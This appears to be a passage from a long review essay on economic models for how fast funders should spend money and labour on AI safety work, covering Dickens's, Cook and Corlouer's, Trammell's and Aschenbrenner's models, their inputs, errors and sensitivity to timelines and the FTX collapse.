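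Both models also assume that preventing a catastrophe is worth the same whenever AGI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* questions this. A longer timeline gives society more time to deal with the other problems from very capable AI, which makes a future without an AI takeover more valuable. But it also makes authoritarian countries likely to control more of that future, which makes the future less valuable. Either model could include this difference in value as another ratio. With the 2026 expert forecast, the second model would again favour later work if success in the later scenario were worth more than 2.2 times as much as success in the early one.

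Forethought thinks efforts to reduce the risk of takeover probably have the most leverage if AGI is two to ten years away. That whole range falls within Cotton-Barratt's early period, so his models can't be used to compare its two ends. He pointed out that anyone can move the dividing line without changing the structure of the analysis. But someone who moved it to five years would need new estimates for every ratio, and the dispute over 2027 would then matter.

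### A fund that decides once a decade

Cotton-Barratt's formulas compare two uses of a little extra work, but do not cover how much of an endowment to spend each year. Michael Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* (2021) addresses that question with a model of a single fund representing all donors to AI safety. Once a decade for two centuries, the donors choose how much to spend on research and invest the rest. Everyone dies if AGI arrives before the donors have paid for enough research. If they have paid for enough by then, humanity survives and they can spend the remaining money on other good things.

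The model has six inputs: the starting capital, the investment return, the median amount of research needed, the spread around that amount, the median date of AGI and the spread around that date. The amount of research and the date of AGI both follow log-normal distributions, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, so someone whose median is 30 years can still find 300 years plausible. For each decade in a schedule, the computer multiplies the chance that AGI arrives then, the chance that the research done so far is enough, and the logarithm of the money left. It adds up these products to score the schedule and searches for the one with the highest total.

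If the median date for AGI is about 2050, spending under the best schedule rises to a peak of roughly 30% of capital per decade, or 3% a year, and falls if that date passes without AGI. If the median is ten years away, the fund spends 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% a year after that. If it is a century away, the fund spends nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

So shorter timelines call for faster spending, as Dickens had expected. He thought the calculation was still worth doing because people have poor intuitions about compound growth and shrinking chances of survival, and views that seem reasonable often turn out to be wrong when someone does the sums. This one might still be wrong, he wrote, but "it's not because of a basic math error". The calculation was also modestly useful because someone could previously have argued that investment returns make waiting worthwhile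 even with a short timeline, and the model gives at least one set of assumptions under which they don't.

Dickens also thought it noteworthy that the best rate never exceeded 5% a year, even with the shortest timeline. This result is much weaker, as his earlier draft shows. In that version, money left over after AGI had no value and the donors simply minimised the chance of extinction. Shorter timelines still meant faster spending, but the fund spent far more each decade, and under some conditions it spent everything at once. He worried that this version "trivialized the question", since donors who can buy only one thing will obviously spend a lot on it, so he gave the leftover money value. That change kept the direction of the advice but greatly lowered the spending rates, which are what a funder would use.

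One reader preferred the earlier version and suggested separating the money for AI safety from the money for other causes from the start. Dickens replied that he had no firm view of the world after AGI. He had changed the model because the same conclusion was more impressive when the money had another use, and he did not claim the new version was more accurate.

The fix also introduces a hidden input. If extinction scores zero and survival scores the logarithm of the remaining capital, the trade-off between them depends on the unit of money. Suppose a fund has $1 billion and a 50% chance of preventing extinction, and can spend half its capital to improve that chance. If the modeller counts in dollars, the spending is worthwhile once it raises the chance to about 51.7%. If she counts in millions of dollars, it has to raise the chance to about 55.6%. Changing the unit alone makes the fund more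 cautious about spending. Because the model has only six inputs, a reader can find this problem with a pocket calculator.

Dickens was open about choosing a model he could solve. He spent some time on models he thought more realistic, in which the danger continues from year to year and donors can keep reducing it, but he couldn't find the best schedule for any of them, even approximately. He settled on a model with a single possible extinction event. He used decisions once a decade because yearly ones would have given his software too many variables.

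### From money to people

A commenter asked Dickens how the model would apply to labour, since the field seemed shorter of people than of money. Dickens first answered that nobody can save labour for later, but then agreed that recruiting people who will work later is much like investing. He therefore kept the model and changed some numbers, assuming that the field had 1% of the labour it would need, that capacity-building earned a 20% return, and that the median date of AGI was 2050. Under these assumptions, the best plan was to do only capacity-building until 2050, and then to put about 30% of each decade's labour into research.

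Most of this result follows from the same arithmetic that tested Ord's hundredfold figure. A field that was at 1% of the required size in 2021 and grew 20% a year would reach that size around 2046. Anyone who accepted the three numbers could have predicted a long period of recruitment without running the model.

The plan's drawback is harder to see in advance. With a median date of 2050, there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives before the field has done any research, and in this model no research means certain extinction. The justification is that so small a field would have had little chance of success anyway. That chance depends on the spread around the amount of research needed, which was not among the three numbers in the example.

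A simplified calculation shows how much the spread in possible difficulty matters. Suppose the field can either put all its labour into research now or first grow for ten years, to about six times its size. If one standard deviation of the difficulty is a factor of ten, research has about a 2% chance of being enough now and 11% after a decade of growth. Waiting is better unless the chance of AGI within the decade is above about 80%. If one standard deviation is a factor of a hundred, the chances are 16% and 27%, and research now is better once the chance of AGI within the decade passes about 42%. A field that is very unsure how hard its problem is should therefore start research sooner, because the problem might be easy. Someone who accepted the forecast by Lifland and colleagues could easily put the chance of AGI between these two thresholds, and would need to think about the difficulty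 of the problem before deciding.

Dickens also noticed that his labour variant wrongly uses up researchers as if they were money. A person who does research this decade can usually do more in the next, so he tried a version in which research labour persists. The best plan was again three decades of pure capacity-building, followed by about 30% research per decade from 2050 to 2080, and almost nothing but capacity-building after that. He wasn't sure he had modelled this correctly, and the final stage gives good reason for doubt. The original model rewards money left over after AGI, and if that term carried over unchanged, this one rewards having many safety researchers left over when their work is finished.

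## A model with forty inputs

A year after Dickens published his six-input model, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built one with around 40 inputs, in which a single funder can change her spending at any time. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, this funder controls all the money that effective altruists have earmarked for risks from AI, and she wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Philip Trammell objected that real funders have to respond to each other. Anyone can enter their own inputs in an online notebook, which then searches for the best spending schedule. Using their own inputs, Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of this money each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that actual spending was at most 3%.

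### From money to a chance of success

The model has three stocks: money, research and influence. Research covers safety knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI systems that the funder's side controls. Influence is control over how AGI gets built, whether through personal connections or through laws. The funder divides her money between research, influence and saving:

yearly change in M = rM − x − y

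Here M is her money, r is its growth rate, x is what she spends on research in a year and y is what she spends on influence. The other two stocks, R for research and I for influence, change as follows:

yearly change in R = x^η₁ · R^α₁ + λ₁R

yearly change in I = y^η₂ · I^α₂ · c + λ₂I

The exponents η₁ and η₂ set how fast returns diminish within a year. The exponents α₁ and α₂ set whether further progress gets easier (values above 0) or harder (values below 0) as a stock grows. The rates λ₁ and λ₂ are negative if old research becomes irrelevant and old influence fades. The factor c falls over time because more groups compete to influence AI developers, so each dollar buys less influence.

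The two stocks combine into preparedness, S:

S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

This is a kind of average, in which γ is the weight on research and ρ determines how well one stock can replace the other. If ρ is 1, a funder can make up for a lack of influence with enough research. If ρ is far below zero, the scarcer stock sets the limit.

Preparedness determines Q, the chance that AGI goes well if it arrives at that moment:

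Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve. Extra preparedness achieves little at first, then a lot, then little again once success is almost certain. S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance, and l is the steepness. (The web text leaves out the "1 ÷", which would make every chance of success greater than 1.)

Finally, the model averages Q over the possible arrival dates:

U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−dt) dt

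The integral runs from today onwards, p(t) is the AI timeline, and d is the discount rate. U is therefore a discounted chance of success, and the best schedule maximizes it.

Finding that schedule is a problem in optimal control, the mathematics of choosing a whole path over time instead of a single number. At each moment, the method values an extra dollar, an extra unit of research and an extra unit of influence by how much each would add to U. On the best path, the last dollar spent on research does as much good as the last dollar spent on influence and the last dollar saved. The computer looks for a path that starts from today's stocks, meets this condition throughout and leaves no money at the end. Several paths can meet the condition, so the computer sometimes returns one that isn't the best.

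### Five minutes for each number

Cook supplied the inputs, and Corlouer did not necessarily endorse them. Cook wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". For most inputs, he gave a range that he was 90% confident contained the true value.

| Input | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money, M | $4 billion | $1–15 billion |
| Growth of money at the start, r | 20% a year | 5–40% |
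| Eventual growth of money | 8.5% a year | 3–15% |
| Discount rate, d | 2% a year | 0.5–5% |
| Returns to research spending, η₁ | 0.3 | 0.1–0.6 |
| Returns to influence spending, η₂ | 0.2 | 0.1–0.5 |
| Effect of existing research on its price, α₁ | 0 | −1.5 to 1 |
| Effect of existing influence on its price, α₂ | 0.3 | −0.75 to 1 |
| Yearly change in old research, λ₁ | −0.03 | −0.2 to −0.01 |
| Yearly change in old influence, λ₂ | −0.25 | −3 to −0.15 |

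Some of the guesses rest on data. The $4 billion assumes that roughly 15% of the main donors' combined fortunes, about $32.3 billion, would go to AI risk. The 20% growth rate comes from comparing that combined fortune with about $10 billion in 2015, and the eventual 8.5% is the historical return on shares in large American companies. Other guesses are close to pure judgement. For λ₁, Cook asked how much of today's research on large language models would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050. He guessed between 1% and 30%, and the value he chose matches the optimistic end.

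Some of these inputs, such as α₁, are very uncertain. If the field has 25 units of research, a dollar buys about 3,000 times as much new research at one end of the range for α₁ as at the other.

Users give the probability of AGI by two dates, such as 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2060, and the notebook fits a log-normal curve through them. They set the difficulty of the problem by giving the chance of success if AGI arrived this year and how steeply that chance rises with preparedness. Cook and Corlouer used 25% and 0.20 for an easy problem, 10% and 0.10 for a medium one, and 4% and 0.05 for a hard one. Under the formula for Q, reaching an even chance of success takes about 5 more units of preparedness in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard case. For comparison, $240 million a year buys about 5 units of research a year. The hard problem is therefore about twelve times as far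 from an even chance as the easy one, which a user choosing between 4% and 25% might not realise.

### The nine schedules

Cook and Corlouer solved the model for three levels of difficulty and three median dates for AGI. The table gives the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030. The figures in brackets show the gain in U over spending 4% a year forever, which they used as a stand-in for what the community was doing.

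| Difficulty | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2040 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (37.6%) | 18% (18.4%) | 15% (11.8%) |
| Medium | 30% (39.3%) | 12% (14.9%) | 10% (12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (12.3%) | 6–8% (5.85%) | 5–9% (1.55%) |

The last row shows ranges for cases where the text gives different figures in different places. In all nine cases, roughly half the money goes to research and half to influence.

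The headline gains also differ between published versions. The summary on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which funded part of the work, gives a gain of 15–50% over a projection of actual spending, while the summary on the Effective Altruism Forum gives 5–35%. Both versions list the same nine gains, of which three fall within 15–50% and six within 5–35%. The website also gives a gain of around 30% for medium difficulty and a 2040 median, where the table has 14.9%. The table is the better source to quote.

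Cook and Corlouer also find that the best schedule is usually 5–15% better than spending only the returns on capital. Because money in this model grows by 20% a year at first, and the rate takes about a decade to fall to 8.5%, a funder who spent only her returns would spend roughly 14% of her capital a year until 2030. With medium difficulty and a 2040 median, the best schedule spends 12% and lets the fund grow. In four of the nine cases, the best schedule therefore spends much more than 3% but less than the returns, which is more patient than the slogan "spend more now" suggests.

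The gains are small compared with the changes in spending. Raising annual spending from 3% to 12% of capital quadruples it, but with an exponent of 0.3, the research done that year rises by only about half. Starting with more money makes a bigger difference than timing the spending well. In Cook and Corlouer's runs, halving the starting capital lowered U from 0.317 to 0.219, and multiplying it by ten raised U to 0.668.

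They cite a second model in support of faster spending. Its funder has a stock of capacity, including money, skills, trust and people, that grows by 40% a year at first and 20% later. She can use up capacity to produce direct work that quickly goes out of date. If the median date for AGI is 2030, the best plan uses up 5–10% of capacity a year. If the median is 2040 or 2050, it uses no more than about 3%. These rates are not directly comparable with the others, because money spent on building capacity doesn't count as spending here. Still, the second model supports high early spending on direct work only for people who expect AGI soon.

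### What one exponent does

Much of this could have been worked out without a computer. If the funder spends the whole $4,000 million on research in a single year, an exponent of 0.3 gives her 4,000^0.3, or about 12 units of research. If she spends $400 million a year for ten years instead, she gets about 6 units a year, or 60 in total. Spreading the money over ten years buys five times as much research, even before counting interest or considering timelines.

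The exponent also makes a long wait less attractive. If she spends $200 million a year for twenty years, earning no interest, she gets 98 units. If she instead invests everything for ten years at 8.5% and spends it evenly over the next ten, she gets only 77. Even at 20% growth, waiting yields 104. Accepting an exponent of 0.3 therefore means accepting most of the case for steady spending that starts now.

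That leaves the question of how much to spend each year. A standard savings formula from economics gives a rough answer. Suppose that AGI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has the same chance h of arriving in every year, and that each unit of research adds equally to the chance of success. The best plan is then to spend a fixed share of capital each year:

share = (h + d − ηr) ÷ (1 − η)

With Cook's inputs and growth at its eventual 8.5%, the formula gives optimal spending rates on research of about 12%, 5% and 3% a year for median dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050. Returns diminish faster for influence, and Cook estimates that each dollar spent on it was already buying about 8% less every year. Counting that decline as extra discounting gives rates for influence of 21%, 15% and 14%. The full model's rates for medium difficulty are 30%, 12% and 10%. For the two later dates, these fall between the formula's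 rates for research and influence.

So a reader with a calculator could have concluded that 3% was too low, at least for influence. But the formula matches the full model partly by luck. At the 20% growth Cook assumed for 2022, the formula implies that a funder who expects AGI around 2040 should spend nothing on research yet. The full model gives a different answer because it includes features the formula leaves out, above all the S-shaped curve.

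### Expected and unexpected results

Several of the model's results are what most people would have guessed. Shorter timelines mean faster spending, as Dickens had already found in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* A higher discount rate and a larger fortune also mean faster spending. If research and influence are poor substitutes, the funder has to spend heavily on influence, because she starts with much less of it in Cook's inputs.

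The spending rate also rises when returns diminish more slowly, which Cook and Corlouer call unsurprising. But their test also changes how much research a given budget buys. They raised the research exponent from 0.3 to 0.45, and because the model counts money in millions of dollars, a budget of $200 million a year then buys more than twice as much research. The funder may be spending faster because returns diminish more slowly or because research is cheaper.

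Slower growth in savings raises the spending rate in the savings formula but lowers it in the full model. In the formula, slower growth gives the funder less reason to save. For a 2030 median, cutting growth from 20% to 5% raises the share spent on research from about 7% to 13%. The full model gives the opposite result probably because of the S-shaped curve. A funder whose money grows quickly will be well prepared later whatever she does now, so an extra dollar saved for that time is worth little. If her money grows slowly, she will still need that dollar later, so she spends less now.

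Cook and Corlouer call an advance warning of AGI a fire alarm. The funder learns that AGI is, say, six months away and can spend some of her remaining money at the last minute. In their runs, an alarm that let the funder spend 10% of her money over six months raised U by 36%. It also raised spending before the alarm. They did not expect this, and the chance to spend late does seem like a reason to hold money back.

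Two of the inputs explain this result. Cook thought that money would buy little in the final months, so he set the exponents for that period at 0.05 for research and 0.1 for influence. A funder who has saved half as much money therefore gets only 3% less last-minute research and 7% less influence. The burst of progress after the alarm hardly depends on her savings, so she has almost no reason to build them up for it. This result does restate an assumption, although it evidently surprised the people who made the assumption.

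It is also unreliable, because Trammell found a mistake in how the model values spending after the alarm, and Cook later wrote that he had not recomputed the results with a corrected method. The nine main schedules assume no alarm, so they are unaffected.

Cook and Corlouer set α₁ at 0.5 for "highly parallel" research, which becomes cheaper as it accumulates because the field can split problems into parts that many people can work on at once. They set it at −0.5 for "highly serial" research, which becomes more expensive because progress comes to depend on a few hard problems that few people can solve. Another surprise was that both settings raised early spending compared with an α₁ of 0. Cook and Corlouer found the serial result harder to understand and planned to return to it.

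The serial result doesn't support Ord's argument from serial depth, the need to do research in stages, because the equation for R contains no stages. If we ignore the slow decay of old research, the final stock depends only on the sum of x^η₁ over all the years, whatever α₁ is. Swapping the amounts spent in 2025 and 2035 would therefore leave the final stock unchanged. The order matters in Ord's argument, so the model can't test his claim.

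Changing α₁ also changes the price of research. With 25 units in stock, raising it to 0.5 makes each dollar five times as productive, and lowering it to −0.5 cuts productivity to a fifth. This may explain the double result, since cheap research makes it possible to reach the steep part of the success curve quickly, while research that keeps getting more expensive removes the reward for saving for a big push later. Nobody has checked this by running the model with the price held fixed.

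The most interesting result is that a harder safety problem calls for faster spending if AGI is likely by 2030 (35% a year, against 25% when safety is easy), but slower spending if the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050. People who see difficulty as a reason to hurry and people who see it as a reason to build up first could therefore both be right, depending on when they expect AGI.

The amount of preparedness needed for an even chance may explain why. When the problem is easy, five units bring the funder to the steep part of the curve, and after another few years she is near the top. She can then spread her remaining money over later years in case AGI is late. When the problem is hard and AGI is close, she never gets near the top, so every extra unit before 2030 still helps. When it is hard but AGI is decades away, she can't afford 64 units today but may be able to in 2040, so she lets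 her money grow.

Someone could have found this argument without a model, but it isn't among the considerations in Ord's essay or the discussion that followed it. The argument depends on the S-shaped curve, which is a substantial assumption about how safety works. With Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule, the first units of work are the most valuable, so there is no steep part later to save up for.

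The same curve produces some exceptions to the general advice. Saving can be best even for someone whose median AGI date is 2030, if today's chance of success is only 0.1%, other catastrophes are unlikely and research can largely replace influence. She saves in case AGI comes late, because only then can she make much difference. Conversely, someone with a 2050 median should spend fast if influence is essential and quickly becoming more expensive. Cook and Corlouer wanted more research on the second case, since the chance to buy influence cheaply won't come back. They had assumed that a dollar bought 40% less influence in 2022 than in 2015 and would eventually buy 98% less.

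### Ranges instead of single guesses

The nine schedules treat each guess as certain. In November 2022, at a reader's suggestion, Cook added a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws the inputs at random from their ranges and scores simple spending rules by their average result. The best fixed rule was to spend 4–6% of capital a year. If the funder could change her rate once, in 2030, the best rule was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% after.

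These rates are well below most of the nine schedules. The rules are much simpler, so the funder can't spend heavily at first and then taper off. In the simulation, her capital can also shrink in bad years. Cook warned that he had used few samples. But if his result is roughly right, spending 4% a year, which was the poor alternative in the nine cases, is among the best fixed rules, and a community spending 3% would be making a small mistake.

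The simulation allowed for a fire alarm, and Cook thought the best rates would probably have been higher without one. The earlier test had found the opposite. The two claims can't both be true for the same inputs, and the mistake in the alarm calculation makes it hard to tell which to trust.

Drawing inputs at random also leaves the equations unchanged. Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was that it doesn't properly account for safety research outside the funder's control, such as work by academics. The funder can ignore this research if there is very little of it, but her schedule hardly matters if there is a great deal. The model also assumes that her spending can't delay AGI, and that there will always be more projects to fund, each slightly less useful than the last. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that actual funders seemed to be short of good large projects and of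 people to assess them.

A month later, Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated what a funder gains by correcting a mistaken timeline. He compared a short timeline, with a median of 2027, and a longer one taken from the forecasting site Metaculus, with a median of 2039. If the short timeline is right, a funder who follows the schedule for the longer one gets a U of 0.178 instead of 0.213, so correcting her mistake improves the result by 20%. If the longer timeline is right and she follows the schedule for the short one, she gets 0.127 instead of 0.172, and correcting the mistake improves the result by 35%. (The post's summary has the larger gain in the wrong direction.)

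Wrongly believing that AGI is near therefore does more harm than wrongly believing that it is far away. Someone who has saved too much can still spend the money after discovering the mistake, but someone who has spent too much can't get it back. This gives anyone unsure of the date a reason to avoid the very high rates in the 2030 column. Cook pointed out that it isn't a reason to avoid a modest increase, because he thought the community was spending too little even for the longer timeline.

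He also found that small changes in a funder's probabilities hardly matter. A funder who raises her probability of the short timeline from 40% to 60% gains almost nothing by recalculating her schedule. This partly answers the complaint that such models only give people their own timelines back, since funders who lean toward different timelines can follow the same schedule, although those who are certain of different dates will get very different ones.

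### Without the FTX fortune

Less than three weeks after Cook and Corlouer published the model, one of its main inputs turned out to be badly wrong. Of the $32.3 billion behind the starting capital, $17 billion was the estimated wealth of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The exchange went bankrupt in November 2022, and his fortune disappeared. The error is an unplanned test of how much the model's advice depended on its inputs. The calculations below use Cook and Corlouer's figures, but Cook and Corlouer did not publish these calculations themselves.

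Without Bankman-Fried, the total falls to $15.3 billion. If AI risk gets the same share as before, the starting money falls from $4 billion to about $1.9 billion, or to $2.3 billion if the share is exactly 15%. Growth since 2015 falls from about 20% a year to 6 or 7%. Both new values lie inside Cook's 90% ranges, but the growth rate is close to the bottom of its range.

Cook and Corlouer had already tried some pessimistic cases. In one, money grows by 10% a year, slowing to 5% within five years, and in another it grows by 5% throughout. The actual figure falls between them. In both cases, the best spending rate was lower than in the main results but still above the community's, and the funder should have spent faster than her money grew. They had also run a case with a tenth of the starting money, in which she saves more at first. The advice to spend more than 3% therefore still held after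 the loss of more than half the money, at least when they changed one input at a time.

But the collapse changed two inputs at once, because one man's fortune had doubled the estimate of the funder's wealth and tripled the estimate of how fast it grew. Tests that change one input while holding the others at their best guesses miss this kind of error. Cook and Corlouer had noted that steady growth was a poor description of a movement that gets much of its money from a few new donors. They tried adding a stream of new donors to the model, though not removing a donor, and doubted that the addition would change the advice much.

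The estimate of actual spending looks less secure than the recommended rate. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021. Cook and Corlouer divided this by a sixth of the $17.8 billion it had available that year, and got 2.6%. But for the model's starting money, they used the October 2022 value of Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, which funds Open Philanthropy and had fallen to $8.2 billion. A sixth of that is about $1.4 billion, and $80 million is 5.9% of it. Using the model's own wealth figure, Open Philanthropy was already spending at about the recommended rate from the Monte Carlo run, even before FTX failed.

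Much of the rise in the spending rate thus came from the losses of 2022, which shrank the capital. A funder who kept her grants the same in dollars would have moved from well below the recommended range to somewhere near it.

Whether she should have raised or lowered her rate next depends on the equations. In the full model, a smaller fortune and slower growth both lower the recommended rate. In the savings formula, the size of the fortune has no effect and slower growth raises the recommended rate. The two agree on the effects of timelines and the discount rate, so a funder who varied only those inputs would not have discovered that they imply opposite changes after a crash.

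## What happens when the equations change

Comparing models that differ in form is the only way to find conflicts like the one between Cook and Corlouer's model and the savings formula. The models below differ in who makes the decision, how safety work affects danger, what counts as success, and whether AI does some of the research.

### One funder or several

Philip Trammell told Cook that his model was largely on the right track for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget and whose spending does not change what AI developers do. That person faces an optimisation problem, and a modeller can add many complications before it becomes too hard to solve. Someone who controls only part of the budget also has to consider how the other funders will respond. This makes the problem a game, and games become too hard to solve after only a few complications. Modellers therefore tend to represent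 either the funders or everything else realistically, but not both.

Trammell's own work uses a simple game between patient and impatient funders of the same cause. A patient funder cares as much about good done in a century as about good done today, while an impatient one cares less about later good, as most people do. In a simplified version with invented numbers, each funder has $100 million, which earns 5% a year. The impatient funder spends 5% of her fund each year, or $5 million. The patient funder thinks the cause should receive 1% of their combined money each year, which is $2 million at first. Since the cause already gets more than he wants, he spends nothing and lets his fund grow. He should start giving only after about 28 years, when he has $400 million, she still has $100 million, and her $5 million is 1% of the total.

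The wait in this example depends only on the difference in patience and the relative size of the funds. A higher investment return enlarges both funds in the same proportion and leaves the 28 years unchanged, so the advice to save doesn't depend on good returns. Trammell estimated that a perfectly patient funder who shares a narrow cause with one equally rich, ordinarily impatient funder should wait about fifty years. For a cause as broad as raising human consumption, he put the wait at around a thousand years. He admitted that the fund would probably not last that long, but thought waiting was still the best policy on average. He made an exception for rare chances to have an outsized long-term effect, and conceded that the argument fails if it is acceptable simply to care less about the future.

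The example leaves out AGI. Suppose that AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, with a median date of 2050, and that it makes any leftover money useless. If returns are logarithmic, this adds about 2.9 percentage points to the share each funder wants to spend each year. The impatient funder now spends $7.9 million a year, and the patient one wants the cause to receive $7.8 million, so he should start spending within about four months. But if he has only $10 million to her $100 million, he should still wait about 30 years, even though AGI will probably arrive first. His small fund is most useful if AGI comes late and her fund has dwindled. Donors with the same values and timeline can therefore get opposite advice depending on how much money they have, which a model with a single funder can't show.

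Cook replied that a single funder was a good enough approximation for AI risk, because the people funding this work share a goal and probably don't affect AI companies' behaviour much. His project had begun with the risk that AI causes vast suffering, for which there was only one large funder. In *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience*, he adds that funders with the same values and beliefs should agree on how much the whole group spends each year, so none of them has a reason to act as the patient one. He says anyone who thinks the group spends too fast should name the belief responsible, such as that AGI is further away, that good projects are scarce now, or that money will still be useful after AGI. Cook's own view depends most on timelines. If he thought AGI less likely than not this century, he would almost certainly want the group to spend less now.

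Cook also suggests that donors who disagree could trade. For example, Bob, who wants to save, could give to Alice's favourite charity for some years, and afterwards Alice would pay into Bob's fund. The trade would be pointless if they agreed about everything, so offering it is a quick way to find out whether they do. Cook's defence of the single funder is reasonable for donors with a common purpose, but weaker for governments and companies, which also pay for safety work and time it for their own reasons.

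### How danger responds to safety work

Leopold Aschenbrenner's growth model has a single planner too, but this planner runs the whole world economy. The hazard rate depends on how much people consume and how much they spend on protection:

δ = δ̄ · C^ε · H^(−β)

Here δ is the hazard rate, C is total consumption, H is the total output of safety goods and δ̄ is a constant. A 1% rise in consumption raises the hazard by about ε%, and a 1% rise in safety output lowers it by about β%. If both grow tenfold, the hazard is multiplied by 10^(ε − β), so it stays the same when ε equals β and roughly doubles when ε exceeds β by 0.3.

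If ε is somewhat larger than β, a growing economy becomes more dangerous unless it moves people into safety work. In the model, the economy eventually makes this shift, because richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. The hazard rises and then falls. Aschenbrenner calls this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that economists use for pollution. But the shift can come too slowly. In an early draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, he warned that catastrophe becomes unavoidable if the scale effect (the excess of ε over β) is too large and the returns to research diminish too fast.

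Ben Snodin and Alex Holness-Tofts reviewed the model with Trammell's help and sorted its conclusions by how well they would hold under different equations. One of the fragile conclusions was that humanity's survival depends on how ε compares with β. They thought it should shift a neutral reader's view only slightly. The exponents might change as safety technology matures, so that today's values would wrongly suggest that humanity is doomed. Society might also switch to safer ways of producing the same goods, which amounts to choosing a lower ε. Trammell had already built a variant with a fixed population. In provisional results, catastrophe was no longer inevitable even with ε far above β, provided that extra consumption loses its value quickly enough.

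They were slightly more confident that faster growth lowers the total risk when there is a Kuznets curve, and that a boom followed by a bust raises it. They thought it robust that richer people will sacrifice more to protect their future, and that a temporary period of high danger can arise from simple assumptions, without a long list of special claims about future technology. They also thought it robust that if we don't know whether growth raises or lowers risk, we might as well speed it up, as long as the direction never changes. If growth always makes things worse and can't be stopped, humanity is doomed anyway. But this argument depends on the direction never changing, and in Aschenbrenner's own model it does change.

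Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, suggest a different form, in which the hazard rises with consumption but never passes a fixed ceiling. They also describe a case that no choice of exponents covers, in which the values of powerful AI become fixed before people realise that consumption is making the world more dangerous. The protective response may then never come.

### The planner who does not exist

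Carl Shulman objected to the planner, since real risks come largely from rivalry between states and firms. Trammell replied that the world underinvests in safety for two separate reasons: each country ignores most of the benefit to other countries, and each generation ignores most of the benefit to later ones. He thought the neglect of later generations mattered far more. If the United States cared equally about the rest of the world, it might be willing to pay about ten times as much to reduce existential risk. If it cared only about what happens within its borders but gave future people there full weight, it might pay many orders of magnitude more. Aschenbrenner's planner can be as impatient as real people, so Trammell concluded that the model assumes away much of the problem but nowhere near all of it.

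Shulman answered that caring about the distant future can make rivalry worse, because it raises the value of controlling that future. For example, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists argued for a preventive war to avert long-run totalitarianism. He also thought that people alive today have enough at stake to justify spending heavily on safety. If a technology had even a 1% chance of destroying society, a rational world regulator would spend immense sums on safety and delay it. Trammell said, tentatively, that he worried somewhat more about carelessness in pursuit of profit than about arms races. Shulman doubted that a rational government would permit such carelessness, but accepted that real governments often fail to serve even their own interests, as they did with the coronavirus.

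Snodin suggested that the model could represent rivalry through its exponents, with better cooperation giving a lower ε or a higher β. This keeps the equation, but the exponents would then change with every treaty and arms race, and he had already identified constant exponents as one of the model's weakest assumptions. It would be better to study rivalry with a model that includes the rivals as separate actors.

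### Later versions of the growth model

By December 2024 the hazard equation was different. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

where A is the level of technology, which also sets the highest possible consumption, and x is the share of that maximum that people actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, through spending or through bans on dangerous products. The new form answers a criticism by David Thorstad. According to a forum *Summary* of his argument, the original model ties risk to consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. In the new equation technology raises the hazard directly.

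Trammell and Aschenbrenner now require β to be larger than α, so a society with better technology can always lower its risk without consuming less than before. Otherwise, catastrophe would be certain unless consumption fell to nothing, and the speed of growth would make no difference. The model therefore now assumes the answer to a question much like the one whose answer Snodin and Holness-Tofts thought fragile. Survival depends on a different number, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1.

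On the best path, the benefit of consuming 1% more must equal the harm from the added risk. The benefit is proportional to C^(1 − γ), and the harm is proportional to the hazard multiplied by the value of civilisation's future. If γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good life can get, so the value of the future levels off while the benefit of extra consumption keeps shrinking. The hazard must therefore shrink too, and it shrinks fast enough that the total risk over all time stays finite. If γ is below 1, the value of the future grows as fast as the benefit, so the hazard settles at a constant level and catastrophe eventually happens.

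Few people would have guessed from the assumptions that survival depends on whether γ exceeds 1. Economists have also estimated γ from ordinary behaviour, which gives it an advantage over ε and β, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite estimates above 1. Even with γ above 1, the hazard falls slowly. In their illustration, γ is 1.5, technology grows 2% a year and the hazard today is about 0.1% a year. Humanity has roughly a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe from now on. Their formula implies that the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. With γ at 1.1, it would take about 730 years.

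They conclude that faster technological progress across the board usually lowers total risk, partly because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage and sooner becomes rich enough to pay for safety. In their illustration, a sudden ten-year leap forward raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

That conclusion depends on safety measures keeping pace with technology, as another example in the same paper shows. Suppose the hazard is A multiplied by x, and x falls as 1/(1 + t)² however fast technology advances. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving indefinitely. If progress speeds up so that A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the total hazard over all time becomes infinite and the chance of survival drops to zero. By the paper's own equation, then, someone who thinks AI capabilities can speed up without safety policy also speeding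 up should expect acceleration to do harm.

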